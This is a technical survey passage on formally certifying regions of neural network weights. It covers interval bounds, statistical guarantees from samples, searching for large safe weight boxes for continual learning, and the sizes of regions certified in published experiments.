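Wicker and colleagues cover a continuous set of inputs by propagating a box of inputs and a box of weights through the network together. The interval rule stays the same, but the first layer receives intervals instead of fixed numbers.

The small network from the previous section shows how covering more inputs reduces the weight variation that can be certified. Its inputs are 1 and 2, its first layer is the identity, its output weights are 2 and −0.5, and all six weights can vary by up to ε. With fixed inputs, the interval rule certified a positive output for ε up to about 0.095. Each input can now also vary by up to η.

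1. The first hidden neuron is at least (1 − ε)(1 − η) − ε(2 + η) = 1 − 3ε − η.
2. The second is at most ε(1 + η) + (1 + ε)(2 + η) = 2 + 3ε + η + 2εη.
3. The output is at least (2 − ε)(1 − 3ε − η) − (0.5 + ε)(2 + 3ε + η + 2εη), which equals 1 − 10.5ε − 2.5η − εη − 2ε²η.

For η = 0.1, this bound is positive for ε up to about 0.071, so covering the extra inputs reduces the half-width by about a quarter. The true minimum is 1 − 10.5ε − 2.5η. The bound is slightly lower because step 1 uses the lowest value of the first input and step 2 uses its highest.

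Varying the input also removes the main advantage of varying only one layer, because the values entering that layer are no longer constants. They now vary along with the weights they are multiplied by. Wicker and colleagues' second method handles these products with linear bounds in both the inputs and the weights. In their collision-avoidance tests, it took about five times as long as using intervals and gave equal or slightly better results.

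A verifier can also divide a large input set into smaller boxes and certify each one over the same weight region. This is practical when the network has few input variables. Dividing the ranges of four variables into ten parts each gives 10,000 boxes, but halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in a small digit image gives 2^784. Proofs over continuous sets of images therefore usually cover small neighborhoods of particular test images, and these proofs do not extend to new images.

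Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, add input changes to the margin formula from their earlier paper. Suppose each input changes by at most η and each weight in layer N by at most ε. Each neuron's sum in layer N then changes by at most

ε‖z‖₁ + η · A · (B + dε),

where z is the list of values that enter layer N for the original input. A neuron's row sum is the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. A is the product of the largest row sums in the earlier layers, B is the largest row sum in layer N, and d is the number of weights entering each of that layer's neurons. The first term is the effect of the weight changes on the original input. The second is the effect of the input change, which the altered weights in layer N may amplify more than the original ones would. The formula then multiplies the total by the sizes of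 the later layers, as in the earlier paper.

If only the first layer of the small network varies and η is 0.1, this formula certifies ε up to about 0.094. The interval rule reaches 0.099, and the true limit is 0.1. The paper's theorem for all layers varying at once reuses the earlier paper's faulty term for weight changes, so the theorem can fail even when the input is fixed.

Tsai and colleagues also trained four-layer digit classifiers and attacked their inputs and weights simultaneously. A network trained to resist input changes was less robust to weight changes than a normally trained one, so robustness to one does not imply robustness to the other. They measured accuracy under a 100-step attack, which gives no guarantee, because a stronger attack might find weights that lower accuracy further.

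### Adding up the probability of weight boxes

Wicker and colleagues use this joint certification to bound the probability that a random draw from a Bayesian neural network is safe for every input in a set. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a weight vector from the distribution.
2. Build a box around it, with each half-width proportional to that weight's variance.
3. Propagate the input set and the weight box together, and keep the box if every possible output is safe.
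4. Repeat many times, merge overlapping boxes so that none of their probability counts twice, and add up the probabilities of the boxes.

The merging step needs care because the smallest box around two overlapping safe boxes can contain corners that lie in neither box and that the verifier has not checked.

Wicker and colleagues mostly use an independent normal distribution for each weight. The probability of a box is then the product of the probabilities that each weight falls within its interval, which shrinks quickly as the number of weights grows. If each interval holds 99 percent of its weight's probability, a box for 1,000 weights holds only about 0.004 percent of the total. For a box to hold 90 percent in a network with a million weights, each interval must extend about 5.3 standard deviations on either side of the mean. A high total therefore depends on certifying wide boxes, because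 it would take an enormous number of narrow ones.

They tested the method on a network with 512 hidden neurons that advises pilots whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. With intervals, they proved a probability of at least 0.974 that a random draw recommends a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute throughout a chosen set of encounters. Linear bounds raised this guarantee to 0.980. Unlike the ACAS Xu tests of Zubair and colleagues, these proofs cover every encounter in the set.

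That set consists of three separate boxes of inputs. Wicker and colleagues bounded the probability for each box and combined the results with the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities. If each box's failure probability is at most 1 percent, the probability of failing on at least one is at most 3 percent. This bound is pessimistic when the same weights fail on several input boxes. Keeping only weight boxes that pass on all three input boxes would avoid double-counting these failures.

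On handwritten digits, they certified a probability above 0.9 for more than half of 100 images, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. For their two-layer networks, each pixel could change by only 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of a gray level in an 8-bit image.

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* adds an upper bound on the probability of safety. To show that a weight box is unsafe, it is enough to find one input on which every network in the box gives a bad output. The algorithm attacks the sampled network to find a candidate input, then propagates the weight box with that input fixed to check the whole box. The probability of safety is at most one minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes.

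A retrained network is not a random draw, so these probabilities do not apply to it. Each certified box is still useful for retraining, however small its probability.

### From a sample to a distribution

Extending a certificate for 10,000 test images to the distribution they came from requires a statistical argument, so the resulting guarantee holds with a stated confidence instead of certainty.

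Let g(x) be 0 if the verifier certifies that every network in T is right on example x, and 1 otherwise. For each network in T, the error on x is at most g(x), so the network's error rate over the distribution is at most the average of g. We only need to estimate this one average from the sample.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading a sample average can be. For n independent draws with values between 0 and 1, the probability that the true average exceeds the sample average by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to an accepted failure probability β and solving for t gives

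t = √(ln(1/β) / (2n)).

With n = 10,000 and β = 0.01, the correction t is about 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. If the verifier certifies 95 percent of the sample, then with 99 percent confidence, every network in the region has an accuracy of at least 93.5 percent on the distribution. Halving the correction takes four times as many examples. With 100 examples, it is 15 points. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues recompute a region from stored data, they draw 200 examples per task, for which the correction would be about 11 points.

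Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also give a correction based on Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance of the scores. For accuracy, where the variance is at most 0.25, it can lower the certified value by 5 percentage points with the same sample size and confidence. They recommend Hoeffding's inequality for bounded scores and propose clipping unbounded ones, such as the usual training loss. An exact calculation is also possible for accuracy, because the number of certified examples follows a binomial distribution. At a certified accuracy of 95 percent, this would shrink the reduction to about half a percentage point.

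The correction must apply to the worst-case score over the region, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write it for the score of the updated network. Their definition of a safe update allows any new dataset, which could be a copy of the evaluation sample. An update trained on that copy might do well on those examples and badly on others, and its sample score would not show this. Using the worst-case score, which their method already computes, fixes the problem.

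Adding up worst cases is more pessimistic than necessary. Suppose a better verifier could compute the highest error rate that any single network in T has on the sample. On average over samples, this rate is at least the worst true error rate in T, and replacing one example changes it by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, a generalization of Hoeffding's, then gives the same correction of 1.5 points.

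The examples must also be independent draws from the distribution of interest. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that this rules out choosing the evaluation examples by a heuristic. It also means the guarantee no longer holds if the inputs in use start to come from a different distribution.

### Choosing the region before drawing the sample

Hoeffding's inequality also requires g to be fixed before the sample is drawn. Since g depends on T, the developer must choose the region without looking at the evaluation examples.

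Suppose one input in ten contains a rare feature, and there are 10,000 equally likely rare features. A sample of 10,000 inputs misses about 9,000 of them. The first-layer weights attached to a missing feature multiply zero on every example, so an optimizer that enlarges the region can widen the intervals of those weights without lowering the certified accuracy on the sample. About 9 percent of new inputs contain one of the missing features, and some networks in the region may get them wrong. Certified accuracy could be 100 percent on the sample, and a correction of 1.5 points would not cover the difference.

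Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the evaluation set as held out from training, but their printed algorithm uses the same dataset to train the network and to compute the region. The simplest fix is to split the data, using one part to choose the region and the other to certify it. The n in the formula is then the number of examples in the second part.

Trying several regions on one sample needs a further correction, because the best result may owe something to luck. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues save regions at intervals during their search, certify each one, and later choose the region that suits the new task. If the developer fixes k regions before drawing the evaluation sample, dividing β by k makes all k bounds hold together with the original confidence:

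t = √(ln(k/β) / (2n)).

With their settings for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, a 200-step search saves a region every 2 steps, which gives 100 regions. With 10,000 fresh examples and 99 percent confidence, covering all 100 regions instead of one raises the correction from 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points. The developer can then choose any of the 100 regions for any reason, including its performance on the new task. With several tasks, the chances of failure add up, so if each of five tasks has a guarantee with 99 percent confidence, all five guarantees hold together with at least 95 percent confidence.

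The same sample can in principle be used for both purposes. The first paper by Tsai and colleagues bounds the share of the population that at least one choice of weights in a box around the network would misclassify. Within the box, each weight in one layer can vary by up to a fixed amount in either direction. The theorem holds simultaneously for all networks whose layers satisfy certain size limits, so the center of the box may depend on the sample.

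This flexibility loosens the bound. With 10,000 examples and 99 percent confidence, one term alone adds 4.9 percentage points, and other terms grow with the layer sizes. Tsai and colleagues call the bound non-vacuous because it falls as the training set grows. Yet for the 60,000 training images in MNIST, the printed formula gives a bound above 100 percent whatever the weights are. A separate evaluation sample gives a far more useful guarantee.

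## How is a large safe region of weights found?

Given a region of weights, a verifier only tries to prove that the property holds there. In the earlier examples, a single number ε described the region, so bisection could find the largest ε that passed. A developer can get more room for retraining by choosing each weight's interval separately, but then there is no single number to bisect. Widening one interval leaves less margin for the others, and a network with a million weights has an enormous number of such trade-offs. Finding a good box, with one interval per weight, is therefore an optimization problem that uses the verifier to check candidate boxes.

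A developer who plans to retrain a network wants the largest box of weights that still passes certification. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) also computes boxes of weights, but its boxes enclose every network that a training process could produce. A smaller box is better for that purpose because it describes the possible outcomes more precisely.

### The maximal-region problem

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call this the maximal locally invariant domain problem:

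maximize the size of T, subject to: for every θ in T, the average of φ over the data distribution is at most δ.

As before, lower values of φ are better. The definition leaves the measure of size open. Nobody can solve the problem in this form, because the set of all acceptable weights can have any shape, so the paper simplifies it in three ways:

1. T must belong to a family that a list of numbers can describe. The experiments use boxes, whose numbers are the lower and upper limits of each weight.
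2. An average over a sample replaces the average over the distribution, which calls for the statistical correction described in the previous section.
3. The interval bound replaces the true worst case over T.

The first and third changes can lead to a smaller box than necessary, but any box that passes the simplified test is still safe on the sample.

The usual measure of size is volume. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same method to reinforcement learning and maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the half-widths, which also maximizes their product and therefore the volume. It uses logarithms because the product itself can be too small for a computer to represent. For example, the product of a million half-widths of 0.01 is 10<sup>−2,000,000</sup>, which a computer rounds to zero.

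A single neuron with inputs 1 and 2 shows how maximizing volume divides the available margin between weights. Suppose its output is 1 and must not become negative, and its two weights have half-widths α₁ and α₂. The lowest possible output is 1 − α₁ − 2α₂. If the half-widths are equal, they can be at most 1/3, which gives a product of 1/9. The box with the largest volume has α₁ = 1/2 and α₂ = 1/4, so each weight uses half of the margin and the product is 1/8.

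### Growing a box under a constraint

To solve the simplified problem, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a Lagrangian, a standard device that combines an objective and a constraint in one formula:

L(α, λ) = size(α) + λ · (δ − B(α)).

Here α lists the limits of the box, and B(α) is the average worst-case score that interval bound propagation computes for it. The multiplier λ is never negative and sets the penalty for violations. The solution is a saddle point, where L is maximized over α and minimized over λ. If B(α) exceeds δ, the second term is negative and raising λ lowers L without limit, so a box that violates the constraint cannot be the solution.

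The algorithm alternates between the two variables:

1. Propagate a batch of examples through the box and compute B(α).
2. Update the price by descent on L: λ becomes λ + η_d · (B(α) − δ), or zero if that is negative.
3. Update the box by ascent on L: α becomes α + η_p · ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient with respect to α.
4. If the original weights now lie outside the box, move its limits to include them.

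The step sizes η_d and η_p control how fast each variable moves. While the box satisfies the constraint, the multiplier λ falls and the box grows. Once the box violates the constraint, λ rises until the updates shrink the intervals that lower L most, which raises L again. In the example with one neuron, the process balances at λ = 2, where the benefit of widening either interval slightly equals the penalty. For their handwritten-digit experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues run 200 such steps on batches of 400 examples.

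The paper prints both updates with the opposite signs, adding the gradient for λ and subtracting it for α. With the Lagrangian above, those updates would shrink the box and lower λ whenever the box violated the constraint. They would be correct if the problem were written as a minimization, with the sign of L reversed. The error probably affects only the printed formulas, since the paper uses an existing library for constrained optimization and obtains boxes of useful size.

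Gradient methods find a local optimum at best. The interval bound for a deep network contains products of half-widths, so different starting points can lead to different boxes, and none of them is guaranteed to be the largest.

### A smooth stand-in for accuracy

The algorithm needs a gradient, but the gradient of accuracy is zero almost everywhere because a tiny change to the box usually leaves the number of certified images the same. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead optimize soft accuracy, the average probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, makes this quantity change smoothly. For the worst case over the box, the method applies softmax to the lower limit of the correct class's score and the upper limits of the other classes' scores.

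Soft accuracy can be higher or lower than accuracy. If a network with two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.6 on every image, its accuracy is 100 percent but its soft accuracy is 0.6. If it gives the correct class a probability of almost 1 on 80 of 100 images and 0.49 on the other 20, its soft accuracy is about 0.9 but its accuracy is only 80 percent. A box that meets a soft threshold of 0.9 may therefore not guarantee 90 percent accuracy.

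After the search, the verifier separately computes the certified accuracy of the finished box. This result is valid regardless of what happened during the search. This also identifies boxes that end slightly outside the constraint because the algorithm used only one batch at a time. If the certified accuracy is below the target, the developer can discard the box or accept the lower guarantee.

Anisimov and colleagues choose a threshold above which the smooth quantity guarantees the property. Their networks choose among several actions, of which M are safe, and always take the most probable one. Let S be the total probability of the safe actions. If the most probable action were unsafe, its probability would be at most 1 − S, and no safe action would have a higher probability than that. S would then be at most M(1 − S), which means it would be at most M/(1 + M). If S is higher than this, the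 chosen action must be safe. The threshold is 1/2 with one safe action and 3/4 with three. They require S to exceed the threshold in every state where an unsafe action exists, so a high S in one state cannot compensate for a low S in another. The test is stricter than necessary, because a network can choose a safe action even when S is below the threshold.

### Why volume is a poor goal

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues followed one search for 1,000 steps and tested how well the network could learn a second task inside the boxes found along the way. The box was still growing at the end, but the network learned the second task best inside boxes from early in the search. They attribute this to the search widening the intervals for weights that hardly affect the output while leaving very narrow intervals for the weights that the next task needs.

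In the one-neuron example, maximizing volume gave each weight an equal share of the margin. If the neuron had 1,000 more weights, each multiplying an input of only 0.01, and its output were still 1, the largest-volume box would give each of the 1,002 weights about a thousandth of the margin. The half-width of the first weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.001, and each new weight would get about 0.1. If the new weights instead had half-widths of 0.01, together they would use only a tenth of the margin, and the first weight could have a half-width of 0.45. The volume would be far smaller, but the two weights that matter on this input could change much more.

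The weights attached to missing rare features in the previous section are the extreme case. Widening their intervals never makes the region unsafe, so its volume has no maximum and the search never converges.

The timing of the differences in width also fits this explanation. When the objective is the sum of logarithms and all intervals start at the same width, the objective alone widens them all at the same rate. Their widths start to differ only once λ is large enough to affect the search, which then narrows the intervals that increase the λ term most and widens those that increase it least. A box saved early therefore has more even widths than one saved late.

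Volume can be a useful objective when the next task depends on inputs that were close to zero in the old one, because the weights on those inputs get wide intervals. Its weakness is that it depends only on the old task. Developers who know something about the next task can instead steer the search toward the weights that task needs.

Because of this weakness, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues stop the search early and keep the boxes saved so far, each with its own certificate. During later training, the algorithm can project the proposed weights onto the nearest box, or try all the boxes and keep the result with the lowest loss on the current batch. Switching between boxes is safe as long as the final weights lie in a box certified for the required accuracy. The boxes all contain the original weights, so they form a connected region, which can have a more useful shape than any single box.

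### Why the early layers barely move

The same trade-off explains why the weights in the first layers of a deep network can vary only slightly. In the earlier example, where each neuron had 100 incoming weights of size 0.1, the interval rule enlarged a deviation tenfold at each layer. If the values entering each layer are similar, a search for the largest volume therefore makes the weight intervals about ten times narrower for each hidden layer further from the output.

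Much of this difference can come from the bound rather than the network. The bound ignores cancellation between positive and negative weights, so the search can treat early weights as far more sensitive than they are.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of sufficiently deep networks can become effectively frozen. For photographs and text, they keep a pretrained network fixed and search for a box only for the weights of the classifier on top of it. Anisimov and colleagues also say that interval bounds loosen with depth, which limits the size of the region, and they suggest tighter methods that need more computation.

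### Shrinking a large box

InterContiNet, the method from *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, works in the opposite direction. It starts with a box that is too large and shrinks it until the verifier can certify enough accuracy. For each task, training has two phases:

1. The algorithm trains the centers of the intervals in the usual way, keeping them inside the previous task's box.
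2. It fixes the centers, sets each half-width to nearly the largest value that fits inside the previous box, and reduces the half-widths by gradient descent on the worst-case loss. It stops when the certified accuracy exceeds a chosen fraction of the network's actual accuracy.

The stopping rule is essential because the worst-case loss is lowest when the half-widths are zero. It also gives the developer one clear setting, the fraction of accuracy to preserve. On clothing images, the network reached 95.3 percent on its first task, so a fraction of 95 percent set a floor of 90.5 percent for its later accuracy on the training images. The algorithm estimates both accuracies from running averages over the last few batches, so proving the floor for the whole training set requires one more pass with the final box.

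InterContiNet needs no projection, because its formulas can only produce intervals that lie inside the old ones. But each new interval must be symmetric around its center, which can exclude usable values. If a weight's old interval runs from 0.40 to 0.60 and training moves its center to 0.57, the new interval can extend at most from 0.54 to 0.60. Future tasks can't use the values from 0.40 to 0.54, even if those values would have worked for the new task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each weight separate lower and upper limits.

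According to the paper, one advantage of the method is its simplicity. Finding the overlap of arbitrary regions is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, but finding the overlap of boxes takes a single pass through the weights. Finding the best box for each task is still not easy. The paper also reports that the first phase takes no more computation than ordinary training, and that interval propagation takes about three times as many operations as a normal pass. The method stores two numbers per weight from the previous task, as many as a common method without guarantees.

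They acknowledge that long task sequences or deep networks could shrink the region to nothing, and they tested how quickly this happens. After five tasks on clothing images, even the strictest setting left some room for learning. On CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, the network could still learn after 20 tasks. Two details weaken this evidence. For the clothing images, they measured the region by the sum of all half-widths, which can stay large when the important weights are frozen. For CIFAR-100, the stopping rule required only 5 percent of the network's own accuracy, so the region came with almost no guarantee.

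Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues object that InterContiNet looks for a valid region rather than the largest one. They also object that shrinking is numerically unstable and tends to make intervals collapse, which they observed in their own tests on handwritten digits. As a sign of this instability, they cite the original InterContiNet settings, where the step size for the half-widths ranges from 1,000 on one version of the digit task to 10⁻²⁰ on a version of CIFAR-10.

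The size of the starting box makes such instability plausible. On the first digit task, InterContiNet starts with half-widths of 1 in a network with two hidden layers of 400 neurons. If an image's pixel values add up to 100, each neuron in the first layer can vary by 100 in either direction. Each neuron in the second layer can then reach about 400 × 100 = 40,000, and an output with equally wide weight intervals can reach about 400 × 40,000 = 16 million. Gradients computed from such bounds can have almost any magnitude. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute the tiny step sizes to looser bounds in larger networks, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the same type of network was trained with a step size of 100 on CIFAR-100.

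The newer method was also faster in a comparison on two digit tasks. Over 50 runs, it took an average of 12.9 seconds to compute the region, compared with 51.8 for InterContiNet. Including training on both tasks, the totals were 43.2 and 70.1 seconds, while ordinary training without a guarantee took 16.1. Computing the region therefore accounts for slightly less than half of the time the new method adds to ordinary training, although the paper attributes most of the added time to it. The rest includes projection during training. The comparison also depends on when each search stops. The new method stops after a fixed number of steps, chosen because longer searches gave less useful boxes.

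### Boxes from a second network

In *HINT*, Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024) argue that InterContiNet has another weakness, which is that intervals for hundreds of thousands of weights are hard to manage and to make overlap across tasks. Their method searches a much smaller space of embeddings, which are short lists of numbers, one for each task. A second network, the hypernetwork, turns each embedding into the weights of the classifier. In one digit experiment, each embedding has 72 numbers, while the classifier has more than 470,000 weights.

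HINT gives each number in the embedding an interval, and interval bound propagation carries these intervals through the hypernetwork to produce an interval for every weight of the classifier. Training combines the normal loss at the center of the weight box with the worst-case loss over the whole box. The half-widths of an embedding's intervals always add up to a set total, so the intervals cannot all collapse to zero. The algorithm raises this total during the first half of training, and the two networks learn to perform well at that size, while HINT neither maximizes nor shrinks the region.

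To get one classifier for all tasks, the developer takes the overlap of the embedding boxes. In this version, each of the M entries has a half-width of γ/M, where γ is the total half-width, and a cosine function keeps each center within γ/M of zero. Every box therefore contains zero, so the overlap cannot be empty. However, it may not contain a good classifier for every task. On CIFAR-100, the shared classifier reached only about 15 percent accuracy.

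Krukowski and colleagues report that HINT was more accurate than InterContiNet in all their direct comparisons and could train larger image classifiers. However, its guarantee against forgetting is weaker. Learning a new task changes the hypernetwork's weights, so an old task's embedding box then produces a different box of classifier weights, which the old certificate does not cover. To discourage such changes, HINT penalizes how far the hypernetwork's outputs move at the two ends and the center of each old embedding box. This makes large changes less likely but does not guarantee a limit on their size.

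Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left HINT out of their comparison because its guarantee is not strictly sound without hard constraints on the hypernetwork. Krukowski and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only while the penalty remains effective. Their theorem assumes that the final hypernetwork still produces good classifiers throughout every old embedding box, which is the main thing a developer would want to prove. A developer who kept the old data could certify the final boxes again, but only after the update, so there would be no guarantee beforehand.

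There is a second gap for convolutional classifiers. During training, HINT runs only two networks, one with every weight at its lower limit and one with every weight at its upper limit, and takes the range between their outputs instead of propagating intervals through the classifier. This range can miss possible outputs. For example, if a network multiplies an input of 1 by a first weight between 0 and 2 and a second between −1 and 1, the two runs give 0 × −1 = 0 and 2 × 1 = 2. But a first weight of 2 and a second of −1 give −2, outside that range. Krukowski and colleagues prove that their range always lies inside the interval bound, and that the two agree if all weights are non-negative. A sound certificate needs a range that contains every possible output, so this shortcut can help with training but cannot provide the proof for ordinary networks, which have weights of both signs.

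## How large are the regions that have been certified?

Most published certificates let only one layer vary, and the certified regions have small half-widths. In tests by Zubair and colleagues, the half-widths were about 0.01 percent of the weight range for a layer with 100 million weights and far larger for small output layers.

If a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, their range is 1, so a half-width of 0.03 percent of that range lets each weight move by up to 0.0003 in either direction. A certificate with this half-width covers rounding only if the weights keep at least 11 bits, and a half-width of 0.01 percent raises the minimum to 13 bits.

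Expressing half-widths as a percentage of the weight range also makes them sensitive to outliers, because the two most extreme weights determine the range. If nearly all weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1 but one is 0.9, the range is 1.0 instead of 0.2, and the same half-width looks five times smaller. Even without outliers, the range is much larger than a typical weight. If 800,000 weights follow a normal distribution, their range is about ten standard deviations, so 0.03 percent of the range is about 0.3 percent of a standard deviation.

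### One layer at a time

The first network that Zubair and colleagues tested classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 99.72 percent accuracy. It has five hidden layers with 1,024, 512, 256, 256 and 256 neurons. They took 200 images that the network classified correctly, 20 of each digit, and let every weight in the first layer vary by 0.03 percent of the range. ModelStar certified 189 images, while their implementation of the method by Weng and colleagues certified 52 over the same region.

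All 189 certificates hold over the same box, so any update inside it preserves all 189 answers. The sample included only images that the network got right, so the certificates don't establish 94.5 percent accuracy on new images.

The other two image classifiers were tested on only 20 images each, because verifying them took much longer. The table lists the results that the paper states exactly or approximately. In each row, every weight in the named layer varies and all other layers stay fixed.

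| Network | Layer that varies | Weights in the layer | Half-width (% of weight range) | Images certified by ModelStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer digit network | First | 802,816 | 0.03 | 189 of 200 |
| Convolutional digit network | First convolutional | 72 | 0.5 | 20 of 20 |
| Convolutional digit network | Second convolutional | 1,152 | 0.2 | 20 of 20 |
| Convolutional digit network | Third convolutional | 4,608 | about 0.05 | 20 of 20 |
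| Convolutional digit network | Fourth convolutional | 18,432 | about 0.04 | 20 of 20 |
| Convolutional digit network | Fifth convolutional | 73,728 | about 0.03 | 20 of 20 |
| VGG19 | First fully connected | 102,760,448 | 0.01 | 15 of 20 |

The method of Weng and colleagues certified 8 of the 20 images on VGG19 at the same half-width. Zubair and colleagues did not vary VGG19's 16 convolutional layers, because the later ones have so many neurons that verification would need too much time and memory.

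The paper plots results for the three fully connected layers of the convolutional digit network. The half-widths tried were 0.1 to 0.25 percent for the first of these layers, 2 to 5 percent for the second, and 15 to 24 percent for the last, which has only 500 weights. In the six-layer network, they rose from 0.02–0.05 percent in the first layer to 0.5–2 percent in the last.

Zubair and colleagues tested two aviation networks differently, using one representative input for each safety property. For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, they tried half-widths from 0.005 percent to at most 1 percent in the first five layers, and up to 10 percent in the sixth. For the network that predicts how long aircraft components will last, they tried 0.01 to 1 percent in the convolutional layers and 0.1 to 5 percent in the fully connected one. The certified size depends on both the property and the layer,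 so no single half-width summarizes the results for either network.

### Two layers together

Zubair and colleagues also let pairs of layers vary in the six-layer digit network. Both layers had the same absolute half-width, given as a percentage of the earlier layer's weight range. For the third and fourth layers together, they tried 0.001 to 0.03 percent, compared with 0.05 to 0.2 percent for the third alone. For the fourth and fifth together, they tried 0.02 to 0.08 percent, compared with 0.1 to 0.4 percent for the fourth alone. If they chose these values to show where certification starts to fail, letting a second layer vary reduces the certifiable half-width by a factor of about five or more.

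For one image of a zero, with the weights in the third and fourth layers varying by 0.01 percent, ModelStar's limits kept the score for zero above every other score. The limits from Weng and colleagues' method were wide enough that they overlapped, so the method could not certify the image, although the network classifies it correctly throughout the box.

None of these experiments varied all the layers of a network at once. A developer who wants to use one of these certificates must therefore freeze all but one or two layers.

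### Running times

Zubair and colleagues ran their tests on a 64-core machine with 512 GB of memory. For the first layer of the six-layer digit network, ModelStar took at most about 15 seconds per image. For the convolutional network, the time scale runs to 800 seconds per image for the first layer and 6,000 seconds for the second. The second layer took longer, even though fewer layers follow it, because its 1,152 weights give the star set far more directions than the first layer's 72.

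The earlier average of two hours per image on VGG19 was for a half-width of 1 percent in the first fully connected layer. At that speed, the same machine would need more than two years for the 10,000 images in the example of a statistical guarantee.

A larger half-width does not always take longer to test, because ModelStar stops checking an image as soon as the star set touches the unsafe set for any wrong class. Failed attempts can therefore be quicker than successful ones in the last layers, where this check takes most of the time.

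### Half-widths in absolute units

Weng and colleagues tested ten-layer, fully connected networks on four image datasets and varied each of the last four layers separately. They give the half-widths without the weight ranges needed to convert them into percentages. They also searched for harmful updates, and the table lists the largest change to any single weight in the updates they found.

| Layer that varies | Certified half-width, MNIST | Harmful change found, MNIST | Certified half-width, CIFAR-10 | Harmful change found, CIFAR-10 |
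|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 10 (output) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |

On MNIST, the certified half-width shrinks by a factor of about 28 from layer 10 to layer 9, then by a factor of 11 to 13 with each earlier layer. The other datasets show a similar decline. If the half-width kept shrinking by a factor of 12 per layer, it would be below 10⁻¹² at the first layer. Computers usually store weights as 32-bit numbers, which are about 7 × 10⁻⁹ apart near 0.1, so a box that narrow would contain no other weights that the computer could store.

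*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* covers a more ambitious case, in which the weights of several layers vary together during continual learning. Its main results report only the sum of all half-widths, not the half-widths of individual weights or layers, so they don't show how far any one weight can move. The paper uses the sum rather than the volume of the box because freezing a single weight makes the volume zero.

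### Why some layers get more room

Zubair and colleagues found that layers with fewer weights generally tolerated larger changes. This is partly because, in a box, all of a neuron's weights can move in the most harmful direction at once, so each additional weight that multiplies a nonzero value reduces the margin. Each neuron in the six-layer network's first layer has 784 incoming weights, compared with 256 for each output neuron.

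The number of ReLU layers after the varied layer also matters, because each may need an approximation. The fourth and fifth layers of the six-layer network each have 256 neurons and 65,536 weights, but at the same percentage half-widths, ModelStar certified fewer images when the fourth layer varied than when the fifth did. Zubair and colleagues attribute this to the additional ReLU layer after the fourth layer.

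In the convolutional network, the half-width falls from 0.5 percent in the first layer to 0.03 percent in the fifth. Depth cannot explain this decrease, because the first layer has the most ReLU layers after it and would have the smallest half-width if depth alone mattered. The decrease is consistent with the number of weights per neuron, which rises from 9 in the first layer to 576 in the fifth. Zubair and colleagues attribute the decrease mainly to the merging of directions, which begins at the third layer.

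The drop in half-width between the second and third layers suggests that merging directions shrinks the certified region. The half-width falls fourfold, from 0.2 to about 0.05 percent, while the number of weights per neuron only doubles, from 72 to 144. From the third layer to the fifth, the number of weights per neuron quadruples, but the half-width falls by less than half. The comparison is not conclusive, because the layers also differ in the values they receive and in their weight ranges. A run that kept the third layer's 4,608 directions separate would show how much merging reduces the half-width, but it would take far longer.

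### The worst case and the typical case

A certificate for a box must cover coordinated weight changes that random noise almost never produces. Suppose a neuron has 4,096 incoming weights, as in VGG19's second fully connected layer, and every input is 1. If all the weights rise by ε, the neuron's sum rises by 4,096ε.

Now suppose each weight instead moves by a random amount, drawn independently and uniformly from the range −ε to ε.

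1. Each change has a variance of ε²/3.
2. The variances of independent changes add up, so the sum has a variance of 4,096ε²/3.
3. The standard deviation is the square root of this, or 64ε/√3, which is about 37ε.

The worst case is therefore about 111 times the typical random shift. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the sum rises by at least a tenth of the worst case is less than one in 700 million. For n inputs of size 1, the worst case is √(3n) times the typical shift, or about 12 times for 50 inputs and 274 times for the 25,088 inputs of VGG19's first fully connected layer.

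A network can withstand random noise far larger than its certified half-width, even if the certificate is exact. Zubair and colleagues acknowledge that their certified sizes may be noticeably smaller than the random changes their networks tolerate. They expect the certified sizes to be closer to the true worst-case limit, but did not measure that gap.

Rounding shows a similar gap. Weng and colleagues rounded the weights of a six-layer network to 6 bits and limited how far each weight could move. Test accuracy was 83.0 percent when the limit was the largest certified half-width among their sample images, and still 76.1 percent when the limit was ten times as large. The rounding method is designed to keep accuracy high, so the weights it produces are far from the worst that the limit allows.

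In *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, one run on clothing images guaranteed only 5 percent of the first task's original accuracy, although the network stayed above 90 percent on that task throughout training.

Retraining also differs from random noise, because a gradient step on a single example changes each incoming weight in proportion to the value it multiplies. If all 4,096 values are 1, all the weights move by the same amount in the same direction, which produces the worst-case shift for a step of that size. Steps on many different examples partly cancel, so neither the random figure of 37ε nor the worst case of 4,096ε predicts an update's effect well.

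### Upper limits from harmful changes

A certified region can be small because the network is fragile or because the proof is loose. Searching for harmful weight changes helps distinguish these causes, because a sound verifier cannot certify an image over a region containing weights that misclassify it.

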